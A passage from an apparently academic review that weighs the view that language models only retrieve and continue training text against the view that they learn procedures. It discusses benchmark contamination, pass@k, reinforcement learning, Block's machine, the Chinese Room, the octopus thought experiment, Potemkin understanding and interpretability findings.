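Defenders of the retrieval account have four main replies to such scores. One is contamination: the test problems, or close copies of them, were in the training text. Shojaee and colleagues found signs of this in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school competition. People did better on the 2025 papers than on the 2024 papers, but models did worse, as one would expect if some of the 2024 problems had leaked into the training text. The difference might have other causes, and the researchers call it only potential evidence.

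Contamination is a weaker objection when researchers generate the problems after a model is trained, as Corrêa and colleagues did, and training data cannot contain the answer to an open problem. The objection is harder to dismiss for FrontierMath. Epoch disclosed in 2025 that OpenAI had paid for the original benchmark and had access to a large share of its problems and solutions. This doesn't mean that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders cannot check whether it did.

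Another reply, often correct, is that the model recombined methods it already had. Gemini 3.1 Pro's reasoning on block-stacking problems often followed a well-known strategy of putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up. But a person who used that strategy on a new arrangement would be applying a method, and would have to keep track of which block is where. Work with influence functions had also suggested that models apply methods, since documents that explained a method affected answers to questions with different numbers. Chollet cannot use this reply to defend his version of the retrieval account, because it predicted that models would fail when a task needed a new combination of familiar operations.

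A third reply is that a model may produce many attempts while a checker picks out the right one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If attempts are independent and each has a 2 per cent chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed 87 per cent of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues report that a language model working with a checker solved 82 per cent of a sample of block-stacking problems, more than any ordinary model had solved alone. Much of that success is due to the checker. But repeated attempts help only if correct ones are reasonably common. If a solution has 30 steps and random guessing gets each step right half the time, a correct solution would come up about once in a billion attempts. The model must therefore already do much better than chance for any of its attempts to be likely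 to pass the checker.

The fourth reply concerns tools and the software around the model. GPT-6 Astra's second score on ARC-AGI-3 was near-perfect because the software preserved more of its working state, so its first score, 62.7 per cent, is the better figure to compare with other models. But preserving notes does not give a model the rules of a game, and the planning tests allowed no tools. When a model writes and runs a program, however, the program may do work that the model cannot. Lawsen asked for code that would produce the long sequence of moves, so the result could not show whether the model was able to carry out the moves itself.

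### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reasoning models improved on nearly all of these tests after reinforcement learning, but researchers disagree about whether the training gave them new abilities or made them use existing ones more often. Yue and colleagues argued for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). According to a summary by Shojaee and colleagues, Yue and colleagues found that models with and without the training reach about the same pass@k given enough attempts.

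An example shows why this matters. Suppose an untrained model solves a problem in 5 per cent of attempts and a trained one in 60 per cent:

| Attempts | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 8 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 64 | 96% | Almost 100% |

The trained model is far more useful, but the two models are nearly equal by the last row. On this measure, training made the model find solutions more often but did not enable it to find new ones.

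Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models, giving each version the same total number of tokens. Pass@k was similar on MATH-500, an established mathematics benchmark. The reasoning versions did better on the 2024 AIME exams, and their lead was larger on the 2025 exams. On the researchers' own puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better at small sizes, the reasoning versions did better at medium sizes, and both failed at large sizes. So the performance of the two versions doesn't always converge, at least within the token budgets tested. The difference may be less visible on older benchmarks because more of their problems have leaked into training data.

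Guessing can also hide a difference in ability. Every answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 1,000 attempts 63 per cent of the time. Convergence at very large k would therefore be weak evidence about ability. Puzzles are a better test because random guessing would almost never produce a valid plan of 100 moves.

The planning results support the view that training adds something substantial, though they compare two different models rather than one model before and after training. GPT-4.1 solved none of the 360 renamed problems and GPT-5 solved 152. Corrêa and colleagues think the likely reason is GPT-5's training on problems that require reasoning. GPT-4.1 could still have the ability at a rate too low to show in 360 problems, but then saying that training merely "surfaced" it would mean very little. If a model succeeds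 once in a million attempts before training and half the time afterwards, most people would call that a new ability.

Huang and colleagues provide some evidence for the other side. They trained a probe to judge from a model's hidden states whether a proposed answer to a planning question was valid. The probe was right 66 per cent of the time on average, while the model's own stated judgements were right only 50 per cent of the time. The hidden states contained some information that was missing from the models' answers, and further training might teach the models to use it. However, the probe's advantage is modest, and it was itself trained on the right answers.

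The dispute has limited bearing on the retrieval account. If reinforcement learning adds procedures, the account fails for reasoning models. If it only makes existing abilities more reliable, the account still depends on how the pretrained model learned those abilities, and that model may have learned them as procedures.

### Measuring distance from the training text

All of these arguments depend on how far a problem is from the training text, which researchers seldom measure. Shojaee and colleagues inferred that large River Crossing puzzles were scarce on the web partly because models failed at them. They also say it is hard to tell which problems are difficult for a model without knowing its training data. Researchers who infer distance from a model's failures can't use those same failures to test whether distance causes failure.

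There are several ways to measure distance without looking at the model's score, and they give conflicting answers:

| Measure | What it implies | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Longest run of words shared with the training text | A renamed block-stacking problem is far away | It ignores shared structure |
| How often the task occurs on the web | A shift of 12 is further away than a shift of 13 | Someone has to decide what counts as the same task |
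| Distance between the model's own embeddings | It depends on the model | It borrows from the model under test |
| Whether a known method solves the problem | Most Olympiad problems are close | Almost any success then counts as close |

The first two measures don't depend on the model, and by those measures the retrieval account has become less well supported. Replacing every name with a random string removes the same shared wording for every model, yet the loss in solved problems ranged from 100 per cent for GPT-4.1 to 6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A defender could reasonably reply that the newer models may have trained on many renamed planning problems, which would bring the test closer to their training text. The companies could settle this by publishing what they trained on.

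The defender could instead use the last measure and say that the model matches a problem's structure. The account is then consistent with the results of the renaming tests, but it no longer predicts that those tests should be difficult. The defender also has to explain how a model detects the same structure under different names and fits the method to the new case, which is most of what the procedure account was meant to describe.

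A fairer test would fix the measure before anyone sees the scores. Researchers could take a model whose training text is public, such as OLMo 2, and count how often each type of problem occurs in that text, including any synthetic problems used in reinforcement learning. They could then pair common and rare problems that take a conventional solver the same number of steps. Proponents of the retrieval account would have to state in advance how large the gap in accuracy should be. Under the procedure account, there should be little or no gap wherever the model had learned the method. However, models with public training text are weaker than the best commercial ones, so a large gap in the weaker models might not exist in the commercial ones.

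## What the mechanism implies about understanding

People often go from "it only retrieves and continues" to "so it doesn't understand" in a single step. Written out, the inference runs as follows:

1. Similarity search and plausible continuation fully describe a language model's outputs.
2. Whatever fully describes the outputs is also all that happens inside the model.
3. A system that only searches for similar text and continues it does not understand anything.
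4. Therefore, a language model does not understand anything.

The evidence counts against premise 1 for the best current models, although it is close to true of passages they recite. Premise 2 is false in general, because different processes can produce the same output. For example, one person may remember that 6 × 7 is 42, while another may work it out by adding sevens.

Refuting the first two premises would not show that a model understands. A pocket calculator follows a procedure, but few people would say it understands arithmetic. The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which nobody can test without some view of what understanding is. On its own, premise 3 commits the redescription fallacy. Several well-known thought experiments could supply the missing argument, but they give different accounts of what the system lacks.

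### Block's machine

Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) tries to refute the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone types. Block considers every conversation that people could type in an hour. English has a finite number of words, so there are finitely many of these conversations. He imagines a large team going through them and keeping those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as his Aunt Bertha would.

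The machine stores the conversations the team kept. When an interrogator types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. If the interrogator answers with C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C, and so on for the rest of the hour.

The machine would converse as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block thinks it has "the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

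This is the best support available for premise 3, since the machine does nothing except find a match and continue it. But Block objects to the simplicity of the machine's processing, not to searching itself. In a note, he adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by cosmic accident, with no programmers to echo, because its information processing would still be "of the most elementary sort". He would call Martians intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently from ours. He doesn't say what richer processing consists of, except that it may involve general principles of learning and problem solving. His argument therefore supports premise 3 only for searches as simple as the machine's.

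The obvious objection is that nobody could build the table. Block takes an estimate that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation needs perhaps 100 sentences, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He also describes a more economical version that stores one reply to each thing the interrogator might say. If the interrogator types half of the 100 sentences, that version still needs (10¹⁵)⁵⁰ = 10⁷⁵⁰ paths.

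Block responds that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. That response is good for his purpose, but it doesn't help apply the example to a real model. No network could hold Block's table or Dalal and Misra's, and a compressed version of Block's would have to generate nearly all of its replies by rule instead of storing them.

However, a small size does not prove that the rules are intelligent. Block suggests that a machine combining a few stored conversations with simple tricks might talk about as well as most people, who get bored and ramble in long conversations. The tricks would be like those of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s, which imitated a psychiatrist by spotting key words such as "father". Such tricks would do poorly on a renamed planning problem. Only studies of the mechanism can show what a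 trained model's rules do, and therefore whether it resembles Block's machine.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested to Block that intelligence might be the capacity to reply sensibly without an exponential explosion of search. A transformer would meet that condition, because its total work grows roughly with the square of the length of the text. Block answers that anyone who adds the condition has accepted his main point, because the condition restricts what may happen inside the system. He also doubts that the condition is enough. A computer that calculated the path of every particle in a philosopher's body could produce the philosopher's replies without the explosion, and he thinks it would arguably not be intelligent either.

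Some philosophers reject the lesson altogether. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. If that is right, people should judge a model by what it writes, and premise 3 loses its best support.

### An argument that covers every program

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle reaches a much broader conclusion than Block. He imagines a man who speaks English but no Chinese, alone in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of English instructions for manipulating them. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and the man follows the book to pass out answers that a native speaker might give, without understanding any of them. In a later summary, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reproduces, Searle calls the boxes "a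 data base" and the book "the program".

Searle's argument does not depend on the database, although the database makes the room resemble the retrieval account. He claims that running a program is never enough by itself for intentionality, the property that makes a thought be about something, such as Paris, because a person could carry out the program by hand and still lack the relevant thoughts. The book could instead contain the rules of long division, or every multiplication in a transformer. If the argument works, a model that had learned every procedure in mathematics would have no more understanding than a phrase book. Anyone who relies on Searle can therefore drop premises 1 and 2, because the conclusion would follow from the model being a program.

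The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* describes the systems reply, which accepts that the man does not understand Chinese but holds that the larger system of man, book and symbols does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. A defender can say that the memorised program remains a separate system from the man who runs it, much as a computer can run a second computer's software.

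Neither side wins this exchange easily, because each relies on an intuition the other does not share. But people who accept the systems reply still have to say which systems understand, since hardly anyone would credit every possible rule book with understanding, and the mechanism matters for that decision. Block takes roughly this view. He thinks some symbol-manipulating systems are intelligent, and that the others are not because the causal relations among their states do not mirror those among our mental states. By his test, the finding that a model computes "Texas" as a step toward "Austin" is some evidence of intelligence, while Searle would give it no weight.

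### The octopus and contact with the world

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, argue that a system trained only on linguistic form (marks, sounds or bytes) cannot learn meaning. The argument reappears in the paper on stochastic parrots. They define understanding an expression as retrieving what the speaker intended to communicate with it, which concerns things outside language. For them, the question is therefore whether a system has access to the right thing to retrieve, not whether it uses retrieval.

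Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and it learns to predict B's replies accurately. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

The octopus can handle small talk. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus has never seen a coconut or a rope. It notices that B used to answer messages containing similar words with "Cool idea, great job!" and sends that. A may be satisfied, but only because she assumes the sender meant something by it. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. Bender and Koller argue that the octopus fails here. When they gave GPT-2 a similar plea, it generated "You're not going to get away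 with this!"

In the bear story, the octopus has had no contact with bears or sticks, and it has also read almost nothing about them, because A and B mostly exchanged trivial notes. A model trained on the web has read a great deal about both. If such a model gave useful advice, that would undermine the prediction that a system trained on form will eventually reveal that it does not understand, though it would not prove that the model knows what "bear" refers to. The argument about contact also does not depend on the retrieval account, because an octopus that had worked out elaborate procedures for predicting B would still have had no contact with coconuts.

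One reply is that much of a concept's content lies in its connections to other concepts. Nobody understands "bachelor" without linking it to "man" and "unmarried", and text is full of such links. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites Piantadosi and Hill for the view that this approach suits language models especially well. However, a network of connections may fit more than one subject. A complete record of Othello moves would fit any other game with the same structure, so something else has to determine which game the record is about.

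Mollo and Millière look to a model's training for what could make its internal states represent things in the world. On one theory of representation, a state has the function of representing bridges if some process selected it for doing so, and it is in error when it responds to anything else. Training selects states, so a model's states could have such functions even if the model has no cameras or hands. Bender and Koller could reply that training on text selects states for predicting the word "bridge", which may not be the same as representing bridges.

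The Othello transformer is a more concrete reply, because it was trained only on the names of moves and still came to represent the state of the board. Kenneth Li compares it to a crow that listens through a window while two friends call out their moves. The crow starts calling out legal moves itself, and the friends find seeds on its perch arranged in the position of the current game. When they rearrange the seeds, the crow calls moves that are legal only in the new position. The crow has clearly learned more than which sounds follow which. But this doesn't show that it knows the seeds stand for discs on a table indoors.

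Bender and Koller's argument also covers fewer systems than it did in 2020. They restrict it to systems trained only to predict strings, and many current models also learn from images. Anthropic's researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responded to descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it. Bender and Koller's second example is a model trained on Java programs without a compiler or any sample inputs and outputs. Reinforcement learning in which a checker runs a model's programs supplies the kind of information that the Java model lacks. It remains unclear how much contact with the world would be enough for understanding.

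### Four standards for understanding

These arguments use different standards, and a system could meet some of them while failing others.

| Standard | What a system must do | Does Block's machine meet it? | Would the truth of the retrieval account settle the matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use across tasks | Define a concept, recognise examples, produce them and correct them | Yes, for an hour | No, because this standard concerns performance alone |
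| Internal structure | Have states whose relations match those of the subject, and use them | No | Largely, if the search compares wording; not if it compares learned features |
| Grounding | Connect words with things outside the text | No, although its programmers did | No, because contact with the world does not depend on how the system processes what it receives |
| Conscious grasp | Have an experience of understanding | Presumably not | Only with a theory of consciousness that rules out such a mechanism |

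Whether a system works by retrieval does not determine whether it is grounded. A robot that worked only by searching its own camera recordings for similar scenes would have plenty of contact with the world, while a theorem prover, which follows a strict procedure instead of retrieving, has almost none.

The evidence from probes, word counts and planning problems helps least when the standard for understanding is conscious grasp. Someone who thinks that consciousness requires a brain will deny it to every language model, whatever its mechanism. The retrieval account would be relevant for someone who ties consciousness to a certain pattern of processing, because it bears on whether models have that pattern. But it is debatable whether understanding needs consciousness, since people understand many things without any accompanying experience, such as the grammar of a sentence they read quickly.

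Whether the retrieval account is true could matter much only if understanding is judged by a model's internal structure. A search that compared wording would not need to represent the subject, but one that compared learned features would rely on what the network had already learned about it.

### Concepts that models define but misapply

People usually judge each other's understanding by asking a few well-chosen questions. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines when that method is valid for a language model. Keyon Vafa also led the research on taxi routes and planetary orbits, in which transformers predicted well without a coherent representation of their subject.

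They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks every relevant statement or example as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*. Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for instance, will reveal the mistake as soon as they define one. A keystone is a smallest set S of questions for which

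f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S implies f = f*

where f can be any interpretation that a person might hold. A model shows "Potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of legend, when it answers every question in S correctly but its own interpretation differs from f* elsewhere. In that case, a good exam score is not evidence that the model understands.

To look for such cases, the researchers took 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias. Seven models defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly:

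| Task | Average error | Lowest error | Highest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Produce an example that meets set constraints | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Change an example so that it does or does not fit | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 52% (Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-R1) |

The figures in the top row are half of the published ones because Mancoridis and colleagues double the error rate on yes-or-no questions so that guessing scores 1. Their score of 0.55 means that 28 per cent of answers were wrong, and people who quote it as 55 per cent have misread the scale.

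In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that did not rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the words did not rhyme. To measure how common such contradictions are, a further test had models write an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge in a separate conversation whether it fit the concept. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted their own answers in about 30 per cent of cases. Two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did so in at most 2 per cent. Yet DeepSeek-R1 was no better than the others at applying concepts overall, so consistency does not ensure that a model applies concepts correctly.

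The researchers also ran an automatic test. After a model answered a benchmark question correctly, it wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its own answers. It also had to write slightly wrong answers and grade those. Its grades differed from the expected ones in about 31 per cent of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model may approve its own mistakes and the test would miss them. That is doubtful, because the test also counts a failure when a model tries to write a wrong answer, accidentally writes a right one and correctly marks it as right. In that case, the model has only failed to invent a convincing error.

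One objection they consider to their main experiment is that giving a correct definition is too weak a test of understanding, since a student may recite the quadratic formula without being able to use it. They therefore required some correct classifications as well, and found that this improved later performance only modestly. But their criterion was harsh, because they counted a concept as understood only if the model got all ten further questions right. A model that is right 90 per cent of the time would get all ten right in only about 35 per cent of attempts.

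The other objection is that people might fail the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues reply with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make. Testing people who had defined the concepts correctly would answer the objection better. Some of the tasks also depend on judgement, such as deciding whether a Reddit post shows a particular bias. Models may make errors with rhyme because tokens do not record how words sound, but that cannot explain the errors in game theory. All the models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates probably do not describe the best current systems.

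The results suggest that these models often failed the standard of use across tasks. This fits the retrieval account fairly well, since definitions of a sonnet or a Nash equilibrium are common in training text and new applications are not. But the results are also consistent with a model having one mechanism for defining a concept and another, less reliable one for using it. GPT-4o's judgement of its own rhyme suggests that it had some ability to recognise rhymes, but that this ability did not control what it wrote.

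### Understanding as internal structure

Beckmann and Queloz start from a view with wide support in epistemology, that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect. They use it to distinguish three kinds of understanding that researchers might find inside a model:

- **Conceptual understanding** links many descriptions of a thing to a single feature.
- **State-of-the-world understanding** links features into facts, such as where a bridge is, and keeps track of facts that change.
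- **Principled understanding** replaces a collection of separate facts with a rule that generates them.

Anthropic's researchers use the Golden Gate Bridge feature as their main example of conceptual understanding. The feature was active when the bridge was mentioned, and it also affected what the model said. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge and described its "beautiful orange color".

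Their evidence for principled understanding is a small transformer that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained to add numbers modulo 113, as on a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 = 126, which wraps round to 13. The transformer trained on only some of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest, as a look-up table would. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

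By then, the transformer was adding the numbers as angles on circles, the method that Kantamneni and Tegmark propose for GPT-J. Simplified, the score it gives to a possible answer c is

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

where the sum runs over five values of k, each a different speed at which the numbers go round the circle. Every term reaches its maximum of 1 at the right answer, 13. At k = 1, the wrong answer 12 scores 0.998, which is almost as good, but at a faster speed such as k = 40 it scores only −0.61. Adding several speeds together therefore singles out 13.

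The transformer gave the same answers to its training sums before and after the jump, although it first recalled them and later calculated them. This is a small, real example of Block's point that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. But Block's table covers every possible conversation, whereas the transformer, while it was still memorising, failed on most of the sums it had not stored. The jump occurred only when training penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions, so it does not guarantee that a large commercial model will learn a rule wherever one exists.

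One objection to Beckmann and Queloz is that the position of a jet stream could be decoded from the numbers inside a climate model, yet nobody says that the climate model understands jet streams. They answer with evidence from the Othello transformer. It represents the board in a simple, linear form, its arrangement of the squares partly resembles the real board, and changing the represented board changes the moves. They concede that some of the resemblance may come from the method of probing. The effect on the moves is much better evidence, but it does not fully answer the objection, because changing the winds in a climate model also changes its forecast.

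A stronger answer is that the transformers learned these structures during training, while programmers wrote the equations in a climate model or a calculator. Block similarly distinguishes a machine's own intelligence from that of its builders. But learning may not make that much difference. A copy of the trained transformer typed in by hand would compute exactly the same thing, and it seems odd to say that only the original understands addition.

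Beckmann and Queloz describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms, from memorised passages and crude shortcuts to general rules, many of which work at the same time. They do not conclude that models understand as people do. They cite Merullo and colleagues, who separated weights that matter a little to many inputs from weights that matter only to a few. Removing the specialised weights suppressed word-for-word recitation and factual recall, but largely preserved logical reasoning and the ability to answer questions about a supplied text. If that separation holds up, premise 3 might apply to only part of what a model does.

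The mixture also affects how much a correct answer proves. Researchers have found a circuit that handles the logical form of syllogisms, but other mechanisms that respond to content can override it. A model is more likely to accept a valid argument about apples and fruit than an equally valid one with the premise that "all vegetations are institutions". People have similar biases, but Beckmann and Queloz think they can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that cover many cases. They argue that good results therefore justify less trust in a model than in a person, since the model's results could come from either a principle or many shortcuts.

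Some of their account may already need revising. They wrote that models typically had trouble discovering new rules while answering, but GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 make that claim harder to maintain. They also saw little sign of central control among a model's mechanisms. Later experiments swapped "France" for "China" in Claude models and changed the answers to several different questions at once, which suggests that some representations serve many tasks. However, the swaps failed often enough that much of the motley mix of mechanisms could remain.
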